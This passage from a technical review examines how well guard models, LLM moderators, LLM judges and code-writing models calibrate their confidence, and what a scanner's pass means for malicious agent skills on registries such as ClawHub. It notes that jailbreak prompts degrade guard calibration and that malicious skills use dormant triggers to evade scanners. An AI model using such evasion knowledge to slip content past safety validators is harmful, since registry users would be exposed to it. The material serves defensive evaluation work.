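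Proper scores don't replace the miss rate either, because they average over all items. Of the five models that Hu ranks, the one with the lowest ECE and log loss also missed the most harmful content.

### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams look drastically different.

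Wide bins tend to hide miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin cancel out. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error and may be far below it. They construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. An image classifier they tested appeared to have a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but using more bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

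Small samples have the opposite effect: they inflate ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps and chance deviations in different bins don't cancel. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 50 verdicts at 90% confidence, observed accuracy will differ from 90% by about 3.4 points on average, just by chance. Ten such bins would give an ECE of about 0.034 for a validator with no calibration error. With 5,000 verdicts in each bin, the ECE would be about 0.003. For the three bins in the 1,000-verdict test, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.011, so most of the measured 0.064 is real calibration error.

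*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating systems with known calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated systems. The study found that detecting a calibration error of 2% takes more than 10,000 items, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% can be detected reliably. A test on 300 items that finds "no significant miscalibration" is therefore weak evidence that a validator reporting 98% confidence is well calibrated.

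Several methods reduce these problems:

- Equal-mass bins contain the same number of verdicts each, instead of covering equal ranges of scores. Roelofs and colleagues found them consistently less biased. Equal-width bins are particularly wasteful for two-way verdicts, whose confidence usually starts at 0.5, so that half of ten bins stay empty.
- The "sweep" method of Roelofs and colleagues increases the number of equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its measurements of language models.
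- Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data set the bins. Their method sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises. The operator has no number of bins to choose.
- A logistic curve fitted to the scores and outcomes needs no bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) reports the slope of such a curve, which is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 for an overconfident one.

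An operator can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval around ECE or the Brier score. This involves drawing items from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculating the measure and repeating the process. Hu did this 2,000 times with about 1,400 items and got intervals for ECE that were mostly four to five points wide. The bootstrap shows how much the result varies but does not remove its bias. It also assumes that the items are independent, so if one publisher uploads 50 near-identical skills, the operator should draw whole publishers rather than single skills.

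Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a related check, which simulates outcomes many times as if the stated probabilities were correct and plots the range of the resulting reliability diagrams. If the real diagram falls outside that range, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed outcomes.

### Scarce harmful items

Even a large sample may contain few harmful items. In the top bin of the 1,000-verdict test, the validator caught 10 of 40 harmful items. The 95% interval for that share is 14% to 40%, compared with 92% to 96% for the share of correct verdicts across the whole bin. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would require nearly 290 harmful items. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need about 29,000 submissions to contain that many, and not all of them would fall in the top bin.

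ECE also changes little with how many of these items the validator catches. For the whole test, it would have been 0.046 if the validator had caught all 40 and 0.074 if it had caught none. The difference would be even smaller at lower prevalence.

When harm is rare, the scores also cluster, because most items look safe and get nearly the same high score. *TCE* (2023) examined models trained on data with very few positive cases and found that most of their predictions fell in a single bin. In that case, ECE does little more than compare the average prediction with the average outcome. Equal-mass bins can divide the cluster only if its scores differ. If a validator gives 99% to nine items in ten, no choice of bins can separate those items.

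Pooling different sources can also hide errors, because overestimates in one group can cancel out underestimates in another. The oral cancer study therefore calculates calibration separately for each held-out group of images. A registry could do the same for new and established publishers.

### Wrong labels

So far the calculations have assumed that the reviewers' labels are correct. Random labeling mistakes make a validator look worse than it is. If reviewers mislabel 2% of items, verdicts that are right 98% of the time will appear right only 96% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated validator will look overconfident. The effect on rare classes is larger. In the top bin, reviewers would label about 11 of the 560 harmless items "harmful". The validator passed nearly all of them, so they would count as misses, and its apparent catch rate would fall from 25% to about 20%.

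Mistakes the reviewers share with the validator are more dangerous because they make the validator look better. Suppose the reviewers overlook the same 30 harmful items that the validator passed. The top bin then appears to be 99% right, and the validator appears to have caught 10 of 10 harmful items. This can easily happen when the labels come from another scanner or a similar language model, and labeling more items the same way would not reveal it.

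Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.89 and 0.87 overall. On the 25 items from the Aegis test set it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. Either many of those labels are doubtful or both models apply a different standard of what is unsafe, and only a human review of the disputed items could determine which.

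Measured calibration also depends on how the labels are defined. Siddiq and colleagues count code as secure only if it works and resists their exploit tests, so broken code counts as insecure even if nobody could attack it. A high-confidence prediction that such code contains no vulnerability would count as wrong. Their tests also cover only the attacks that someone wrote into them, so some code labelled secure may have other flaws. An operator who labels skills by running them in a test environment faces the same limit, because a skill that waits a week before it steals anything will be labelled harmless.

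## How well calibrated current validators are

In most published tests, automated reviewers give confidence scores that are too high, though the size of the error varies widely with the model and the content. The evidence comes mostly from guard models and general-purpose language models. None of the main studies covers a skill scanner such as ClawHub's, so their results apply only by analogy to a "high" confidence rating on a ClawHub page.

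### Guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad audit of guard model calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, testing nine open models on twelve public datasets. Six of the models can classify both user prompts and chatbot responses, while the other three classify only responses. Each guard answers with one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and its confidence is the rescaled probability of the chosen word.

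The guards' average ECE on prompts ranged from 0.144 for the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard to 0.285 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a classifier from the HarmBench test suite.

The same guard could be well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on a set of 100 plainly harmful requests but 0.338 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. An operator therefore can't reliably predict a guard's calibration on its own traffic from a single published ECE.

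Most of the guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%, far more often than their accuracy justified. Liu and colleagues class six guards as overconfident in the full set of reliability diagrams, but not MD-Judge or NVIDIA's two Aegis guards.

According to the reported error rates, the three versions of Llama Guard mostly err by missing harm. On one set of 1,725 prompts, 44% of them harmful, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.4% of the harmless prompts and missed 34.9% of the harmful ones. These rates imply that about 22% of the prompts it passed were harmful and about 8% of those it flagged were harmless. On one set of responses the pattern was reversed, with 35.3% of the harmless responses flagged and 3.7% of the harmful ones missed.

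Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, made calibration worse for some guards. HarmBench contains both plain harmful prompts and jailbreak versions, which allows a rough comparison of ECE:

| Guard | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.303 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.088 | 0.462 |
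| Aegis Defensive | 0.505 | 0.404 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.594 | 0.544 |
| WildGuard | 0.063 | 0.349 |

The three guards with the lowest calibration error on plain prompts did much worse on jailbreak prompts. The other three were already so badly calibrated on plain prompts that jailbreaks changed little. WildGuard still classified the jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are right). An operator who checked only its verdicts would not have noticed that its confidence scores had become unreliable.

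Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on jailbreak responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from another model, Solar. Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own Llama models, which may explain part of the difference. However, each group contained only 33 to 69 responses, and samples that small inflate ECE and make it erratic. Most guards had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because these chatbots refused the requests and clear refusals are easy to classify.

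Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest at separating safe from unsafe content, but it had a higher ECE and gave more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.043 for a guard that outputs only a label.

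Training can also improve calibration as a side effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to respond to a text's meaning rather than its wording, which cut ECE by 35–40% for Llama Guard models. Granite Guardian models were fairly well calibrated before this training and remained so. Guard models can therefore avoid large calibration errors, although the best figures come from developers who tested their own systems.

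### General-purpose models as moderators

Many operators use a general-purpose language model as the validator, as ClawHub does. Hu tested six such models on Safety-Flag's seven datasets, using about 200 items from each. The items include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, everyday moral judgements, jailbreaks, offensive dialogue and hateful statements that contain no slurs. Each model chose option A to flag an item or option B to pass it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the probability the model gave to the chosen letter.

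All six models were overconfident. On average they were 94% confident and right 74% of the time. The table gives each model's error rates and ECE, with the token-based figure split by the item's true class.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE, token-based | On harmful items | On harmless items | ECE, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.088 |
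| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 0.189 |

The first two rows have almost the same ECE, but OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items and Qwen2.5-32B misses fewer than one in ten. OLMo is the best calibrated of the six by written confidence. Its poor calibration on harmful items shows only when ECE is calculated separately by class, at 0.310 for harmful items and 0.063 for harmless ones. One item it passed was a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

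Llama-3.1-8B has the opposite fault. It flags 85% of harmless content, including a sentence by someone who found it freeing to come out to their parents. Because it flags almost everything, it is nearly always right about harmful items, and its ECE on them is only 0.030.

OLMo also looks better calibrated when the datasets are pooled. Its pooled ECE is 0.127, but its average over the seven datasets is 0.172. Part of that difference arises because small samples bias ECE upward, and part because errors in opposite directions cancel in the pool. OLMo's ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses where it missed 94% of the harmful items, but 0.039 on Aegis.

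These error rates depend partly on which letter stands for which answer. When Hu swapped the letters, so that A meant "pass" and B meant "flag", the main type of error changed in four of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On the moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Llama's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions without moving the letters changed the main type of error in only one case. The rates in the table therefore apply to each model with one particular prompt, and an operator who changes the prompt needs to measure them again.

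Hu ran four guards on the same items, leaving out the moral judgements because the guards' policies don't cover them:

| Validator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, mean | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

All four guards had a lower ECE and fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it passes much of the content labelled harmful in the datasets. The Aegis and WildGuard figures are probably too favourable, because both guards' training data overlaps with the datasets of the same names. On datasets without known overlap, the guards' ECE averaged 0.13.

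Such a guard may therefore pass harmful content that its policy doesn't cover, and a confidence score that refers to the policy will not reflect this. Hu also shows that a simple correction removes much of the six models' overconfidence, but it changes none of their verdicts, so they still miss the same harmful content.

### Models that rate the security of their own code

Siddiq and colleagues studied a task closer to security scanning. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks prone to security flaws. In a separate request, each model then estimated the probability that its code was secure. The researchers ran the code against functional tests and known attacks.

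Only 12–15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, compared with 16–17% of Gemini's and 5–7% of Qwen's. The models' stated confidence that the code was secure was far higher, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.463 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.254 for Gemini and 0.414 for Qwen. Of all GPT-4o-mini's programs, 33.9% were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Because this "false trust" rate is a share of all programs, it understates the risk for someone who accepts only high-confidence code. About 14% of all the programs were secure, so at least 70% of the high-confidence ones must have been insecure.

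Another part of the paper puts GPT-4o-mini's false trust at 16.9% and its ECE at 0.411 for what appears to be the same test. Even on those figures, more than half of the high-confidence programs were insecure. The comparison with larger projects uses the lower figures:

| Model | ECE, single programs | ECE, repositories | False trust, single programs | False trust, repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
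| GPT-4o-mini | 0.411 | 0.697 | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.161 | 0.721 | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.241 | 0.734 | 9.0% | 73.9% |

In the repository test, the models had to fix real vulnerabilities in existing C, Java, PHP and Python projects. GPT-4o-mini's fixes were secure 16.4% of the time and its false trust was 83.2%, so it must have given high confidence to nearly every insecure fix.

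Much of the increase has little to do with security, because the study counts broken code as insecure. Siddiq and colleagues attribute 82% of the rise in ECE for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini and 45% for Qwen to fixes that kept the project from building. Among fixes that built, ECE was still 0.50 to 0.52, which is 0.04 above the single-program figure for GPT-4o-mini and 0.27 above it for Gemini.

The study also compared ways of obtaining the confidence scores. In one, the model wrote 20 programs for each task, and each program's confidence was the share of those 20 that passed the security tests. If 3 passed, all 20 received a confidence of 15%. ECE was close to zero by construction, because 15% of the programs were secure, but the score did not distinguish the three secure programs from the other seventeen. The method also requires the test results, so a validator cannot use it on untested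 code.

Asking the model to list possible vulnerabilities before it gave a number had mixed effects. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. For GPT-4o-mini, ECE was 0.55 at the lowest temperature and below 0.10 at the higher ones. The share of secure programs barely changed, so temperature affected the stated confidence much more than the security of the code.

A model that misses a flaw when it writes code may well miss it again when it reviews that code. A different model might catch the flaw or might be equally overconfident, and this experiment can't show which. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also no longer current when the researchers ran the tests in February 2026. The results are strong evidence against accepting code because the model that wrote it is confident, but only weak evidence about how a current model rates code it didn't write.

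### Language-model judges

Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. These judges resemble validators more closely, since they review work they did not produce. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. For each pair, the judge chooses the better answer and writes a confidence from 0 to 100.

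ECE ranged from about 0.12 for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.39 and chose the right answer 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was only 20%, so far below chance that it suggests a problem beyond weak judgement, such as unusable answers. This makes its ECE hard to interpret.

The difficulty of the test set explains much of the variation in calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges on JudgeBench and an easier set, RewardBench. Every judge's written confidence had a lower ECE on RewardBench. One small judge that Meta had trained for the task had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench.

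Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges report high confidence on both sets, which roughly matches their accuracy on the easy items. A judge that always reports 95% confidence looks well calibrated on a test where it is right 95% of the time, but is 30 points overconfident on one where it is right 65% of the time. A validator whose maker tested it on obvious malware may look calibrated for the same reason.

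The study also trained a probe, a small model that estimates confidence from the judge's internal activations. For the six judges with a conventional architecture, the probe had a lower ECE than written confidence on JudgeBench but a higher one on RewardBench, the easier set, where it was underconfident. A security team may still prefer the probe, because underconfidence on easy items leads to extra reviews, while overconfidence on hard ones lets errors through.

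Afrin and Shihab show how far calibration can shift between kinds of task. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. The average Brier score was 0.414 for eight small judges, 0.299 for four newer ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The small judges' numbers were therefore worse than no information when read as probabilities, and Claude's were only slightly better than none.

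A correction that works in one domain may not help in another. Afrin and Shihab fitted standard corrections to each judge in one domain and applied them in the others. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities, worsened the Brier score in 34% of 448 such transfers among the small judges. It worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers among the four newer judges, because their original scores needed less correction.

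The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two domains was a poor guide to which transfers would go badly. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was only 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Sixteen labelled answers from the new domain were more useful, since a one-parameter correction fitted to them worsened the Brier score in only 9% of transfers. Each domain had just 40 answers, so results for single transfers are noisy and only the averages deserve much weight.

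### Current frontier models

Evidence on the newest models comes mainly from general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their written confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly states its chance of being right. Two models did better than the human tester. More reasoning effort and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

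*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of commercial models. The models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This matches the results for judges, where the same level of confidence was too high on a hard set and about right on an easy one. Models that reason before answering gave finer-grained confidence estimates.

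Newer models are still overconfident, though the best of them can match a person on some tests. These results do not establish how the same models perform when they look for hidden malice in a skill. A multiple-choice question contains everything the model needs to consider, whereas the author of a malicious skill may have designed part of it to escape notice.

Outsiders also can't calculate a token-based ECE for some commercial models because the interface hides the token probabilities. Hu had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which was included for comparison and missed 19.4% of harmful items. Anyone who uses such a model as a validator has to rely on its written confidence or on agreement between repeated runs.

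### Written and token-based confidence

The studies differ on whether written confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. Hu found a lower ECE for written confidence in all six models. Tian and colleagues found the same for six of eight judges, including GPT-4o (0.39 against 0.45), but token probabilities were better calibrated for DeepSeek-R1 (0.07 against 0.12) and Mistral-Nemo.

Siddiq and colleagues found the largest gap, with an ECE of about 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini's written estimates. However, the token figure is based on the probabilities of the tokens in the code itself, not the probability of answering "secure". Insecure code can still be ordinary code that a model produces with high probability, so the figure is weak evidence about how well calibrated a verdict's token probability is.

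Written confidence scores may have a lower ECE simply because they are less extreme. In Hu's tests, they were also worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones for all six models. In tests by Tian and colleagues, agreement between ten runs had a higher ECE than written confidence for GPT-4o but a lower one for DeepSeek-R1. The safest course is to measure every available kind of confidence score on the operator's own items, using a proper scoring rule as well as ECE.

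### Causes of miscalibration

One likely cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. According to the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), models are often well calibrated after their initial training but lose much of that calibration in later stages. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, may make the model's probabilities less well calibrated.

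Initial training minimises log loss on the next token, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Later training mostly rewards the preferred answer, and a model can get that reward by putting nearly all the probability on that answer. This is a plausible mechanism, but the comparisons between guards and judges don't isolate it from other differences between the models.

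Reasoning can also push probabilities to the extremes, because the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were practically zero or one. Such scores leave almost no room to adjust a threshold. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

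Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. It also flagged harmless content far less often, so part of the improvement came from better verdicts.

Written confidence has a different weakness, which is coarseness. On Hu's scale from 1 to 10, a model can't express the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of error, which matters to a registry that passes thousands of skills. Models also sometimes fail to write a usable number. In Afrin and Shihab's study, up to 21% of one judge's answers lacked one, and the rate varied between 2% and 11% when the researchers reworded the prompt. They replaced missing numbers with 0.5 and found this did not affect their conclusions, but an operator who does the same without disclosing it will record scores the model never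 gave.

Some of a model's confidence comes from a bias towards one answer rather than from the item it is reviewing. Liu and colleagues gave the guards a prompt containing only a single space. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, whereas Aegis Defensive gave it only 29.4%. Replacing the space with the word "unsafe" cut the first Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%, although the word alone asks for nothing harmful.

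Guards can also base their scores on the wrong part of a conversation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's response with a space, Llama Guard 3 gave the response a 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. An empty response is equally harmless in both cases, so the score depended largely on the prompt. A response may therefore score as safe because the prompt was harmless.

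Unfamiliar content is the factor most consistently linked to poor calibration across the studies. Calibration was worse for jailbreaks, for responses from some chatbots and for harder comparisons, while the confidence scores stayed high. Liu and colleagues found no higher ECE for longer jailbreak prompts, which suggests that the jailbreak itself, rather than prompt length, causes the errors. Attackers choose their own content, so a security validator will keep receiving items unlike those in its test set, and its measured calibration is probably a best case.

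Some of the measured error may come from the labels. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 had their highest ECE, 0.347 and 0.334, on prompts from the Aegis dataset, where Hu's two relabelling models also disagreed most with the original labels. Aegis annotators could mark an item as "needs caution", and anyone reducing the labels to "safe" and "unsafe" has to decide where those items belong. Part of the apparent overconfidence here may therefore be a disagreement about policy. Label problems can't easily explain the results on HarmBench, where every plain prompt asks for something harmful and the first Llama Guard still missed half of them.

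## What a pass means when threats are rare

The test sets behind these results contain a far higher share of harmful items than most validators receive in normal use, so passes look less reliable in testing than they would be in practice. Where threats are rare, nearly all passes are safe even if the validator is weak. Anyone who relies on the share of safe passes needs to know how much of it is due to the validator and how much to the rarity of threats.

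### Deriving the false omission rate

If all we know about a skill is that it passed, the probability that it is harmful is the false omission rate. This rate can be calculated from the prevalence π of harmful skills, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f.

A harmful skill passes with probability m, so harmful skills that pass make up π × m of all submissions. A harmless skill passes with probability 1 − f, so harmless skills that pass make up (1 − π) × (1 − f). Bayes' rule divides the first share by the sum of the two:

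P(harmful | pass) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

In the example of 10,000 skills, 1% are malicious, and the validator misses 40% of those and flags 2% of the harmless ones. By the formula, the probability that a passed skill is malicious is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.9702), or 0.41%, which matches the 40 malicious skills among 9,742 passes.

The miss rate (m) and false-alarm rate (f) are properties of the validator, but prevalence (π) depends on what people submit. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial signals, explains that the reliability of a positive or negative result depends on both the test and the prevalence. Ignoring prevalence is the base-rate fallacy. When harm is rare, the false omission rate is roughly π × m / (1 − f), so halving the prevalence roughly halves it, even if the validator hasn't improved.

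### Two scanners in a registry of 10,000 skills

Yang and colleagues measured both error rates for several skill scanners, including Skill-vetter and ClawHub's static engine. Skill-vetter is a set of review instructions that a coding agent follows. With Qwen3.6 as its model, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. ClawHub's static engine, which applies fixed rules, caught 7.4% of malicious skills and flagged no harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious.

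| | No scanner | ClawHub's static engine alone | Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 0 | 7 | 93 |
| Malicious skills passed | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 0 | 0 | 624 |
| Harmless skills passed | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,276 |
| All skills passed | 10,000 | 9,993 | 9,283 |
| Share of passes that are safe | 99.00% | 99.07% | 99.92% |

The static engine lets through 13 times as many malicious skills as skill-vetter, yet the share of passed skills that are safe differs by less than one percentage point between the two. When only 1% of skills are malicious, passing every skill already gives a share of 99%, and a perfect scanner would raise it only to 100%.

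ClawHub's defence combines the engine with other scanners and a language-model judge. Yang and colleagues ran the engine alone and counted only its "malicious" verdict as a block, so the 7.4% is not the catch rate of ClawHub's whole review.

Flags are less often right when threats are rare. Here only 93 of skill-vetter's 717 flags, or 13%, would be right. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this problem in security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, which argued that intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high catch rate. The scanner in *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem. On a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 95% of its flags were right, but when it scanned 150,108 public skills, reviewers confirmed only 400 of its 620 flags, or 65%. Operators soon notice false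 alarms because someone has to review them, but a misleadingly high share of safe passes creates no such work.

The share of safe passes changes just as much between settings. In the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, 60% of the skills were malicious. Skill-vetter passed 614 skills, 62 of them malicious, so 89.9% of its passes were safe. For the static engine, the share was 41.9%. The 89.9% and the 99.92% come from the same error rates and differ only because of prevalence. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives a similar warning about precision, the share of flags that are right, when a test set contains too many threats. A buyer who sees "99.9% of passed items are safe" in a vendor's brochure should ask for the two error rates and recalculate the figure for their own traffic.

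### The likelihood ratio of a pass

Bayes' rule is simpler when written with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prevalence of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. After a pass,

odds of harm after the pass = odds of harm before × m / (1 − f)

The factor m / (1 − f) is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is the rate at which harmful items pass divided by the rate at which harmless ones do. A pass multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the pass carries no information, and if it is 0, harmful items never pass. The ratio is 0.070 / 0.937, or about 0.075, for skill-vetter and 0.926 / 1, or about 0.93, for the static engine. A pass from skill-vetter therefore divides the odds of harm by about 13, while a pass from the engine lowers them by about 7%.

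| Probability of harm before the scan | After a pass from skill-vetter | After a pass from the static engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0075% | 0.093% |
| 1% | 0.075% | 0.93% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| 60% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Suppose a stranger sends someone a link to a skill, and the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the skill is malicious. A pass from skill-vetter would lower that chance to 7%, which many people would still find too high. A pass from the static engine should barely reduce the recipient's suspicion.

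The miss rate alone does not measure this effect. A validator that flags half of all items at random catches half of the threats, but its likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 7.7% of harmful items in Hu's tests, close to skill-vetter's 7.0%. But it also flagged 85% of harmless items, passing only 15%, so its likelihood ratio was 0.077 / 0.15, or 0.51.

If two scanners pass the same skill, reviewers can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the scanners' errors are independent among malicious skills and among safe ones. A second scanner that misses the same threats as the first adds little evidence. The likelihood ratio for a pass is an average over all passes, but if a validator gives graded scores, reviewers can use a separate ratio for each score.

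Unlike the false omission rate, the likelihood ratio does not depend on prevalence, but it does depend on the kind of threat. When Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter with the same model on another benchmark, SkillSafetyBench, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills and flagged about 2 of 112 harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.72. At a prevalence of 1%, the false omission rate would be 0.72%, nearly ten times the figure in the marketplace example.

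### How common malicious skills are

The 1% in the example is an assumption. Most large studies have found smaller shares, but none of them measured the true prevalence.

In the ClawHub snapshot that Koc and colleagues published, 206 of 67,453 skills (0.31%) had the verdict "malicious". The paper explicitly avoids estimating prevalence from these automated verdicts. Treating 0.31% as the prevalence would assume that ClawHub's review misses no malicious skills, and anyone relying on a pass needs to know whether that is true. Some of the 206 may also be abuse tools that would not harm the person installing them.

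Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two other registries, or 0.16%. They searched for suspicious patterns, found 4,287 candidates, and ran each one in an isolated environment. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that showed signs of malicious behaviour. The other 94,093 skills matched no pattern, so the team did not run them.

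The researchers call the 157 a lower bound. They checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates that their pipeline had not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks it had missed. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not activated during the 60-second test. If these rates hold for all unconfirmed candidates, the share of malicious skills rises to 0.24% if none of the dormant triggers is malicious, and to about 4% if all of them are. A stricter definition lowers the share. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and required evidence of malicious intent, they kept only 95.

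Two other studies show how much the count depends on the detector and the reviewers. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, confirmed 131 malicious skills among 134,934, including 48 of 30,228 on ClawHub. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 on ClawHub, which by their account hosted just over 30,000 skills in March 2026. Both teams reviewed only what their own scanners had flagged, though they may have captured the registry at different times. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 confirmed cases on ClawHub and notes that its reviewers did not have time to check every flag.

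Unreviewed flags are no better for estimating how common threats are. *Context Matters* (2026) found that 46.8% of skills on ClawHub were reported as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the scanners could produce this spread even if threats were equally common on all three marketplaces.

Prevalence also changes over time. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes that registries and users remove malicious skills once they discover them, so a later snapshot can understate how many there were. During an attack campaign, the share can be far above 1%. Koc and colleagues cite an early audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of more than 800, roughly 20% of the registry. At 20% prevalence, about 1.8% of the skills that skill-vetter passes would be malicious,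 a higher risk than taking an unscanned skill from a registry with 1% prevalence.

### Installing many passed skills

A small risk per skill adds up for someone who installs many. If each passed skill has the same probability r of being malicious, independently of the others, the chance of at least one malicious skill among n is

1 − (1 − r)^n

At skill-vetter's false omission rate of 0.075%, there is a 3.7% chance that at least one of 50 passed skills is malicious. The chance is 37% for 50 skills passed by the static engine and 39% for 50 unscanned skills. If a company's staff install about 920 different skills that skill-vetter passed, there is a 50% chance that at least one is malicious, although 99.92% of passed skills are safe.

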